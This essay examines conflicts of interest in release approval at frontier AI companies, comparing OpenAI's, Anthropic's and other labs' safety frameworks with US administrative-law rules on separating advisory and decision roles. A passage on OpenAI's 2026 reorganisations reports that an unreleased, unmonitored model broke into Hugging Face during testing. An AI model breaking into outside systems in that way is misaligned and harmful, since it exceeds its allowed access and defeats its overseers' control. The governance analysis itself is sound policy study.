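# Separating safety advice from release approval inside AI companies

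## Advising on a product and approving its release

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ people to work out what serious harm a new model could do and how to prevent it. These people spend much of their time on enabling work, which means advising the team that is building a product, designing safeguards for it, testing it and helping prepare it for launch. Some of them also have a say at the release gate, where a named person or body may approve a model's release, attach conditions to it, delay it or refuse it.

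Someone who both advises on a product and approves its release may have a structural conflict, which is one that comes from a person's role, reporting line or past work on a matter. An honest, scrupulous engineer can have such a conflict as easily as a careless one. Whether advising and approving conflict in this way depends a good deal on who does what between training and release.

The companies wrote most of the rules for release approval themselves. The large developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and approvals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their common features include a timetable for tests before and after deployment, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against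 it are ready, and some form of internal and external oversight.

### Six jobs between training and release

OpenAI describes its steps in enough detail to follow a model through them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety framework, much of which dates from 2023. But the Preparedness Framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*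 announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

Suppose, then, that OpenAI is training a model that looks likely to reach High in biology.

*Advising* starts early and produces the fewest written records. Safety specialists tell the product team which features will cause problems, who should get access and what evidence the launch will need. OpenAI's framework requires written reports for later steps but not for this one.

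*Building safeguards* overlaps with the advice. OpenAI starts this work once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has. Engineers may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add monitors that catch misuse, or restrict access to users whose identity the company has checked. Someone also has to choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what score is good enough. The framework does not bar people who helped build a safeguard from making those choices.

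*Testing* must show what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold. To measure capability, staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. The company decides in advance which scores suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, experts may try to misuse the model by hand, or outside evaluators may run laboratory studies. The findings go into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk.

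The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports and *recommends* what to do. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones or a different form of release. OpenAI also wants the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, so the group is already expected to consider the effect on the product at this step.

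The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, *decides* whether to release the product. That person may accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without one.

*Overseeing* means checking the decision and the process behind it. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. An internal audit unit, which examines whether a company's controls work and reports to its board, could also do part of this job. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discuss what such a unit could do at AI developers. Few companies have committed to internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of the twelve companies it graded a score of zero on involving internal audit.

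OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate controls for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If that becomes normal practice, there will be several points of approval, and the people who advise between them may face the same decision-makers each time.

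One person or team can hold several of these jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a unit that both assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI denied it and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. On either account, the company now divides the work by subject. That does not separate the jobs, since the leader for biology and chemistry may still run both the tests and the safeguards.

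Overlaps can also occur later in the process. An advisory group that rejects a set of safeguards and proposes better ones will then have to judge whether its own proposal is enough. A senior researcher may sit on such a group and also manage the team whose report it is reviewing. A chief executive who makes the final decision also sets the budget for the safeguards that the decision depends on.

Some of these overlaps matter more than others. Engineers who test their own filter may miss a flaw, but somebody at a later step can still catch it. If those engineers also write the recommendation, there may be nobody left who has both the knowledge to catch the flaw and the standing to raise it.

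### Three sources of conflict

At least three different things can bend a reviewer's judgement, and people often run them together.

Reviewers may be judging their own work. An engineer who has spent four months on a filter and must then advise whether it is good enough can say no only by reporting that those four months of work failed. The engineer has also grown used to the assumptions behind the design and may no longer notice them. A similar problem occurs in litigation. *Separation of Functions at the FERC*, an article about the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission by its former acting general counsel, says that staff who have prepared and argued a case have a "will-to-win" that prevents them from giving impartial advice on it.

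A reviewer may also depend on the people under review. Even if the reviewer built neither the filter nor the product, the executive who wants the launch may control the reviewer's promotion, budget or reappointment. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. A reviewer can have this conflict on the first day, without any past involvement in the work.

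Sharing the product team's targets is a separate issue. A reviewer who has to meet the same launch date as the product team, or who also holds shares that rise with a successful release, loses something by refusing approval even when nobody applies pressure. There is little evidence that AI companies are moving toward shared targets. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions, as one sign of the commercial race, that corporate research teams are becoming tightly integrated with product teams. Teams that work closely together can still have different goals, though those goals would probably converge over time.

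Fixing one conflict of interest can leave the others in place. If the company brings in an engineer from another project to review the filter, the reviewer is no longer judging their own work but still reports to the same executive and holds the same shares. If it instead gives the original engineer a fixed term and has them report to the board, they become less dependent on the executive but are still attached to the filter. Even outsiders are not fully independent, because the company chooses them and controls what they can see. When OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessing its models from inside the company in November 2026, the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* included conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

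These conflicts all usually push towards approval, though there are probably exceptions. For example, a team that has built its reputation on finding dangers may be slow to accept that a model is safe.

### The comparison with administrative law

American administrative law addresses a related problem with a rule called separation of functions. The Constitution allows a single federal agency to investigate a company, argue the case against it and then decide the case. Within the agency, however, those who investigate or argue a case may not decide it or privately advise those who do. They can still testify or argue in the open hearing, where the other side can answer them. Congress wrote the rule into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, with exceptions that include agency heads and first applications for a licence. The rule is more modest than the constitutional separation of powers,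 which divides government into legislature, executive and courts. Strauss argues in *The Place of Agencies in Government* that, below the very top of government, lawyers should give up that rigid division and think in terms of separated functions and checks and balances.

The comparison is useful because agencies have had combined roles for about a century and have left a record of rules, court cases and criticism. Shulman (1981), in *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications*, recounts how a committee set up by the US Attorney General split over combined roles in 1941. A minority wanted one agency to make policy and another to decide cases. The majority thought this expensive and unnecessary for fairness, and preferred to divide the staff within a single agency.

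Agencies have since been criticised for both strict and loose rules. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, official inquiries criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for rules so strict that they cut commissioners off from their own experts. The Environmental Protection Agency had looser rules, and critics accused it of neglecting fairness. An AI company choosing between strict and loose arrangements faces much the same trade-off, with far less experience to draw on.

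One limit of the comparison with administrative law is that a private company owes its product teams no due process. An agency has to act fairly because its decisions can affect a person's property or liberty, and the losing party can go to court and complain about who advised the judge. A product manager whose launch slips by a month has no such claim, and it is hard to see who else would. A company can therefore borrow designs from administrative law, such as a ban on private advice or a separate chain of supervision, but that law does not oblige it to adopt them.

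Any duty has to come from elsewhere, and so far the newer AI laws have left companies considerable discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For more detail on who governs a deployment, it refers readers to an appendix of the company's own Preparedness Framework.

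The other limit is the direction of the bias. The law mostly guards against a judge who is hostile to the accused because of the influence of an investigator who has spent a year building the case. The 1941 committee had investigators and advocates in mind when it said that a man "who has buried himself on one side of an issue" could no longer decide it dispassionately. At an AI company, the worry is that the person approving a release will be lenient towards work he or she helped to make.

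Concerns about lenient staff also arise in law. Shulman observes that in licensing cases, applicants fear hostile staff, while opponents of the licence fear staff who have promoted the applicant's position and then advise the decision-maker in private. Neutral staff can attract complaints too. In the dispute over a water permit for the Seabrook nuclear plant, the Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to take no side at the hearing, and some of them later advised the agency's head on the decision. An environmental group argued that the staff had neglected a duty to fight for the environment, but the court rejected the argument.

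Licensing is therefore the closest legal parallel to a model release, but opponents of a power plant can attend the licensing hearing and object. Nobody at a release meeting has the job of arguing against the launch unless the company creates that job, and the members of the public who would bear the harm usually will not know that the meeting is taking place. Leniency is also harder to notice than hostility, because a team will complain if it fails to get approval but has no reason to complain if it gets approval too easily.

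People who share the worry broadly take one of three positions on the remedy. Some would separate the roles, so that nobody who advised on a model or built its safeguards helps approve it or privately advises whoever does. Others would combine the roles, because the people who know a model best are the most likely to see what is wrong with it. A third group would rely on outside authority, because a chief executive who can rewrite the company's internal rules is not really bound by them.

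## Who advises and who approves at AI companies

Senior executives make the final decision on a release at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company has a body outside management that can review that decision. OpenAI has published the more detailed account of its process. The account is clear about who decides and who oversees, but much less clear about who advises the product team, who builds the safeguards, and whether the same people write the evidence used to make the decision.

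### The rules in force at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision procedure is in Appendix B of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. Two weeks before giving Astra that designation, OpenAI had announced a rewrite because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was therefore applying rules it had already called out of date to its first Critical model.

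At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training continues. In November, it described a required review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and from there to release.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives less detail about who decides. OpenAI writes only that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved", without naming an approver. It does specify legal responsibility. One OpenAI company answers for compliance with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for compliance with the European code of practice. For European purposes, the Irish company's board oversees the risks that the framework covers. These include smaller disasters than those in the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. When publishing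 the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The table below combines Appendix B with what OpenAI and the press have disclosed about reporting lines. The first three rows are partly inference, because the framework does not assign those jobs to particular teams.

| Job | Who does it | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Safety staff, working with research and product teams | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
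| Building safeguards | Probably the safety teams, which have separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Saachi Jain, head of safety, and then Glaese |
| Testing | Probably the same teams, with outside evaluators when OpenAI thinks them necessary | Jain and then Glaese |
| Recommending | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee, who appoints its members and chair |
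| Deciding | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Overseeing | Safety and Security Committee; for European purposes, also the board of OpenAI Ireland | The board of the OpenAI Foundation |

### From the first report to the chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has influence well before it makes a recommendation. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI uses them to set its capability thresholds. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. That decision is final, although most of what the group produces is advice.

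After staff run the automated tests, the group receives the Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, rather than rely on scores alone. If the scores stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model has not reached High and recommend no further action.

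If the model is judged to be below the threshold, the framework does not require new safeguards, so nobody has to decide whether such safeguards are good enough. A lenient reading of an ambiguous test result can therefore do as much damage as a lenient assessment of safeguards, and it would leave less evidence.

For a model above the threshold, the group then reads the Safeguards Report. OpenAI does not say who writes either report, so the people who design a filter and choose its pass mark may also write the evidence about it that the group reads.

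The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, and OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a launch warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026, OpenAI let in four organisations to assess its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the framework, outside opinion on a release is optional, and the group treats it as one part of the evidence.

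This step could make the group more lenient over time because OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards. Reuse saves work, since most launches may need few new ones, but it also means that on later launches the group will often review a safeguard it has already accepted. If it finds a serious fault, it will also have found that an earlier product was released with the same fault.

The group also considers what other developers have released when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These are real constraints, particularly the public acknowledgement. Still, the decision to lower requirements is probably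 the part of the procedure most exposed to commercial pressure, because it only comes up when a competitor has just released a model.

The chief executive or a designee picks the group's members and its chair. If the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it, so the group's recommendation may reflect only the chair's view.

The recommendation then goes to the same chief executive or designee, who accepts any remaining risk in a release. OpenAI also says the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a launch by declining to finish its review.

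People outside OpenAI might not learn of a disagreement between the group and the leadership. OpenAI commits to recording the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, and can raise concerns if they think the company has broken its own policy. OpenAI gives the public its reasoning for deploying a major model, but it does not explicitly commit to announcing that the leadership rejected the group's advice. An employee who requested the summary and then saw the launch could work that out.

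The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the group. The group would then make decisions rather than only advise, but this change alone would not make it independent, because the leadership would still appoint its members each year. The leadership might also take more care to appoint agreeable members if the group's decisions were binding.

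OpenAI uses stricter separation elsewhere in the same framework. For High models, it requires that access to systems and data follow "separation of duties", a security practice that divides a sensitive task so that no single person controls all of it. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and outside auditors regularly check the security controls. OpenAI evidently considers such rules practical, at least for protecting against theft and rogue insiders, but the framework has no equivalent rule for release.

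### The committee above the chief executive

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Fortune (2025), it had four members in November 2025, including its chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. The foundation later announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's AI testing centre, would join.

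Kolter and Christiano have more distance from the business than the Safety Advisory Group does. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board, and both are only non-voting observers on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped to develop the method of training models from human feedback. That work is several years old and probably creates little attachment to the safeguards on a current model. At the government centre, Christiano steps aside from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

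The two boards are not fully separate, because Bret Taylor chairs both. The Foundation also holds a significant share of the company, so the body that oversees safety gains financially when releases succeed. OpenAI has tried to address this in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed its 2025 restructuring. The commitments include a promise that decisions about safety come before financial considerations. The promise sets the priority between the two interests, but directors still have to notice when they conflict.

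The committee also depends on management for much of what it knows. OpenAI gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports from leadership. Kolter has access to what the company's board receives about safety decisions. Appendix B does not give the committee its own staff to repeat tests, or require the Safety Advisory Group to send its advice directly to the committee. If a Safeguards Report left out an awkward result, the committee would need to know enough to ask for it.

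Appendix B also predates the change of structure. It refers to a single OpenAI board, which may reverse a decision or order a different course, but there are now two boards. The Foundation's board presumably holds this power, since the Foundation controls the company and the committee is part of that board. Kolter told Fortune that the committee would keep the authority it already had. It would be better if the framework specified which board holds the power.

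Changes to the rules follow a similar path. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents important ones to the committee and to the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI must then publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

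### The reorganisations of July and August 2026

The framework assigns responsibilities to committees and job titles. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed many of the people in those roles and many of the reporting lines.

In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which draws on a report in Wired, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems.

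Chen's reason was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is an argument for the same people to do more enabling work and have more influence over approval. People who want advisers to stay out of approval would object to this, while those who think the best-informed people should decide would welcome it, because a safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except delay it.

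Heidecke's job already included both building safeguards and testing them before the merger. It covered the alignment of models, which includes training them to behave safely, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The merger changed who supervises this work. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, and so has an interest in getting new models finished as well as in finding their faults. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's safety team has lost independence or leverage since July, and such a loss would be hard to observe from outside.

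It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation under a research leader. It had also closed several specialised teams: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October when its leader resigned, and Mission Alignment in February 2026 after 16 months. These teams had different purposes, and their closures don't prove that the company punished any of them for raising objections. But people who expect their team to last a year or two probably feel less secure opposing a launch.

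In August the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes, in a correction added after OpenAI's reply, that neither side disputes that the work was divided by subject. The article had originally said that the people responsible worked inside the teams that ship the product, whereas OpenAI replied that they report to the head of safety. This difference matters more for release approval than whether a team still exists, because a biology specialist whose promotion depends on a product executive has a conflict of interest that one under the head of safety does not. On OpenAI's account, though, the head of safety presumably reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

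The Next Web argues that dividing the work by subject also means no single team now sees the whole picture. The Safety Advisory Group could combine the findings, since it reviews the reports on every tracked capability, but its members are leaders from across the company who probably cannot follow each model as closely as a full-time team would. In favor of the new arrangement, the article says that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that are then forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers may see problems sooner.

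Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left OpenAI in July. Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, around when OpenAI put all its safety governance under that group, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The chair is meant to rotate under the framework, so Agarwal may have handed over the role before leaving. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The May 2026 framework lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Within three months, the people in both positions had left or changed jobs.

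OpenAI has not disclosed who decided in August to pause about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. By then it had found that Astra might have reached the Critical level. One of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-source AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent extra computing.

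The pause is some evidence that the new structure can still restrain the company. But even a fully independent release approval process would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing, before there was any release to approve.

### Anthropic's two approvers and its trust

Anthropic revises its safety framework much more often than OpenAI does. It rewrote the framework in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. Version 3.4, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

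The February rewrite changed what Anthropic must decide before a release. Earlier versions committed the company to measures that would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals set the pace. In place of the old commitment, it publishes Risk Reports, which explain what its models can do, how they could cause harm, which protections are in place, and whether Anthropic believes the benefits to the world justify the risks.

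Two competent engineers with the same data should usually agree on whether a filter stops enough dangerous requests, because that is largely a technical question. The question of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is much more open, so people who want the model released will find it easier to argue their side, and the choice of who makes the judgement matters more.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the last before the rewrite, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company designs and carries out the policy properly. If the two decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust elects some of the company's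 directors. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the policy's third version as "similar to those in our previous RSP".

Having two approvers gives some protection against a chief executive who is in a hurry. But under version 2.2, the officer both oversaw how staff carried out the policy and approved decisions to train or deploy a model. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee and can probably speak more freely to the chief executive, but usually also owns many shares and has spent years building the technology under review, both of which increase the conflict of interest.

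The trust has gained some influence since then. Anthropic (2026) lists three changes in version 3.2, from April 2026. The trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report, has the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. The approval power addresses the risk that a company will pick reviewers who are likely to agree with it. At OpenAI, by comparison, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to seek an outside opinion. None of the three changes lets the trust stop a release.

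Anthropic also plans to have at least one "credible, candid and disinterested" outside reviewer examine the Risk Reports once its models can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of AI researchers. It would count this threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

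Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. In February 2026, under the older rules, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The trust's new power to request a review is useful here because the trust can act without waiting for the company to declare that a threshold has been met.

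The company has also judged its own compliance. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area lacked the safety margin the policy described. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay does look trivial, but the weak tests are more serious, since a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability will make the model look safe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but its own employees assessed how much the lapses mattered. In 2026 the company widened the channels for employees to report violations and added a way to make informal inquiries.

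Some of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its own commitments. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using a model internally. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It publishes safety goals for itself in a separate roadmap, but these are also not binding, and the company grades its own progress on them.

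The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, but criticises it for retreating from its earlier commitments to pause. Both judgements seem fair, because Anthropic now lets outsiders see more of its reasoning but has also given itself more freedom to decide how to act on it.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports resemble ones Anthropic had already adopted, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which capabilities to track. But METR cautions that each company's policy is unique, and the companies differ on who gives approval.

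Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff prepare a response plan when a model reaches an early warning level for a dangerous capability, and corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. This gives the council more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The council's independence depends on who its members are and whether they helped build the model or its safeguards.

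Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, sets out an arrangement closer to OpenAI's. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Because of their governance role, these executives may have less to gain from a launch than a chief executive does, although they work for the same company.

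Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, includes the product side most explicitly. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment of remaining risk, joined by specialists from other fields as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more information or requires further safeguards. A team can therefore help review the risk of something it built.

These three documents are from early 2025, and the companies may since have changed who approves what. They are still useful for comparison because they include the main alternatives to a chief executive who decides with advice from a committee.

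Microsoft's framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. When a company's framework does not mention internal audit, outsiders cannot tell much from the omission, because the company may have auditors who examine model releases anyway, or a capable audit department that never looks at them.

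## The case for keeping advisers out of approval

People who want to keep advisers out of approval are asking for a limited change. A company would not need a second safety department, and its engineers could still tell the approvers anything they knew about a model. But engineers who had done enabling work on that model could not speak privately with the person who approves its release. They would have to speak openly, take questions and then leave the decision to others.

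American lawmakers and judges developed this arrangement for agencies they did not want to break up. Their procedures suit a courtroom better than a meeting about a product launch, but most of their reasons apply to both.

### Prosecutors who were also judges

Complaints about the combined powers of American agencies grew along with the agencies. Senator Norris proposed a separate administrative court in 1929, and more bills followed. President Roosevelt then appointed a committee on the management of the executive branch, usually called the Brownlow Committee after its chairman, Louis Brownlow. In 1937 the committee stated the complaint in the form later reformers kept repeating.

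The committee objected that in the regulatory commissions "the same men are obliged to serve both as prosecutors and as judges". It thought this was unfair to the people on trial and bad for public confidence, because anyone who lost a case could suspect that the commission had merely found reasons for what it already believed as prosecutor. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the passage in *Administrative Procedure Act* (1945), its report recommending the future act to the Senate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a comparable position when it reviews safeguards it proposed itself, and outsiders could reasonably have the same suspicion.

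The Brownlow Committee wanted to separate the functions and the staff completely. In 1940 Congress passed the Walter-Logan bill, which would have given boards of three agency employees 30 days to decide disputes. Roosevelt vetoed it, partly because a committee under the Attorney General was about to report. Congress enacted a less complete separation nine years after the Brownlow Committee's proposal.

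That committee's staff had studied the main agencies one by one. In 1941 its majority proposed keeping each agency whole but giving it a separate unit of hearing commissioners, who would only preside at hearings and decide cases. The majority argued that a person who has spent months on one side loses detachment. It also argued that investigators who helped decide a case would probably bring in facts they had found privately, which no witness had sworn to and the other side had had no chance to dispute. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later relied on both reasons to work out what Congress meant in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980).

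Even a fair-minded adviser can give an approver incomplete information. Suppose an engineer who worked on a biology filter tells an approver over lunch that the outside testers never got past it. That may be true, but the approver does not know how long the testers tried, and a colleague who knows they had only two days is not there to say so.

The war delayed legislation, but in 1946 both houses passed the Administrative Procedure Act without opposition. The Attorney General's Committee had favoured short appointments for hearing officers, subject to approval by a special office. Congress was stricter, giving the officers secure salaries and letting them stay in post during good behaviour. OpenAI's one-year terms for members of its advisory group are closer to the plan Congress rejected, but OpenAI has no special office to approve the appointments.

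### What section 554(d) forbids

The rule is now section 554(d) of title 5 of the US Code. A company could adopt some of its parts without the others.

| Part of the rule | At an agency | Nearest equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the decision | Staff who investigated or argued a case may not help decide it or advise on the decision | People who built a model's safeguards or prepared its launch neither approve the release nor privately brief the approver |
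| Related cases | The bar extends to any factually related case | The bar follows a safeguard when the company reuses it in a later model |
| Open evidence | The same staff may appear as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings | Engineers present their evidence at a recorded meeting where others can question them |
| Private consultation | A hearing officer may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and can take part | Reviewers ask factual questions in writing, and everyone involved can read the answers |
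| Supervision | A hearing officer may not work under an investigator or prosecutor | Reviewers do not report to whoever is responsible for the model or its safeguards |

Congress also required the officer who hears the evidence to write the initial or recommended decision, unless that officer becomes unavailable. Without this requirement, an agency could hold a fair hearing and then have someone more sympathetic to its position write the decision.

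Investigators and prosecutors can still take part in open proceedings, though the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted them to get no better treatment there than a private party. This access largely addresses the worry that separation wastes knowledge. Under the same rule at an AI company, the engineer who built a filter can explain it to the approvers in an open meeting for as long as they like, but can't discuss it with them privately afterwards, when nobody else is there to object.

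Congress applied the rule only to cases that another statute requires an agency to decide on the record after a hearing, and it exempted first licences, utility rates and the heads of agencies. It also left out decisions that rest on inspections, tests or elections, because it thought a hearing was the wrong way to settle them. The exception for tests makes sense where a score settles the matter, because a biased reviewer can then do little harm. It seems a poor fit for model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both leave a good deal to somebody's judgement after the scores come in.

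A company that adopted the rule would also have to work out who actually decides. Freedman (1970), in *Administrative Procedure and the Control of Foreign Direct Investment*, considered this problem for a federal office inside a larger department. He concluded that Congress meant to identify whoever had the power to take final action, regardless of titles and organisation charts. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee has that power for most releases, but the advisory group has the final word on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model at all. If OpenAI separated the roles only at the last step, an adviser could still help decide that the framework did not apply.

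### Titles and actual involvement

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the purpose of the rule in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). Wong, a Chinese sailor, had overstayed his shore leave, and an immigrant inspector heard his case and recommended deportation. The inspector had not investigated Wong, but all the inspectors both investigated and heard cases, so one might judge a colleague's investigation one day and have that colleague judge his own the next. No separate prosecutor attended, so the inspector also had to cross-examine Wong's witnesses and present the government's evidence.

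Justice Jackson called the hearing "a perfect exemplification of the practices so unanimously condemned", and the Court ordered Wong's release. Jackson conceded that Congress had not required complete separation and that the rule would cost the Immigration Service money and inconvenience it. But he thought Congress had already decided that greater fairness was worth it.

Wong's case is a warning against having two safeguard engineers review each other's filters, a remedy many companies would find natural. Neither engineer would be judging their own work, but each might be lenient, knowing that the other would review their filters in turn.

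Congress soon restored the old deportation procedure and exempted it from the rule. Hearing officers now worked under the district directors who ran the investigations. The Court accepted this arrangement in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), a decision that *The Combination of Functions in Administrative Actions* (Rotunda, 1971) describes as substantially a reversal. Justice Black dissented, objecting to "letting a prosecutor judge the very case he prosecutes" or supervise the person who judges it. People who favour separation have to accept that much of its legal force came from a statute, and that Congress could remove it with another.

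*Grolier* concerned a judge who had previously been an adviser. The Federal Trade Commission accused Grolier, which sold encyclopaedias door to door, of deceptive sales practices. The third judge in the case, Theodore von Brand, had been legal adviser to one of the commissioners from 1963 to 1971, while the agency was investigating Grolier on and off. He disclosed this four months before the hearings ended. He said that he did not recall working on the matter.

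Grolier argued that an adviser must be presumed to know about every case in the office, which would have disqualified von Brand from any case the agency had investigated in those eight years. The commission replied that the rule covered only people employed in its investigating and prosecuting branches. On that view, an adviser could lose all objectivity about a company and later judge a case against it. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments and asked what von Brand had done. The law disqualified him if he had learned private information about the case, even if he had since forgotten it, or if he had been involved enough to develop a "will to win".

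The court ruled that Grolier had to prove the involvement, but it would not let the commission withhold everything that might prove it. It set aside the order against Grolier and told the commission to reconsider how much it should disclose.

To apply this test, an AI company would need to know who had advised on what. OpenAI's framework does not require a written record of early advice, so the company might have to rely on people's memories. A simple log of who worked on each safeguard would provide most of this information and take little effort to keep.

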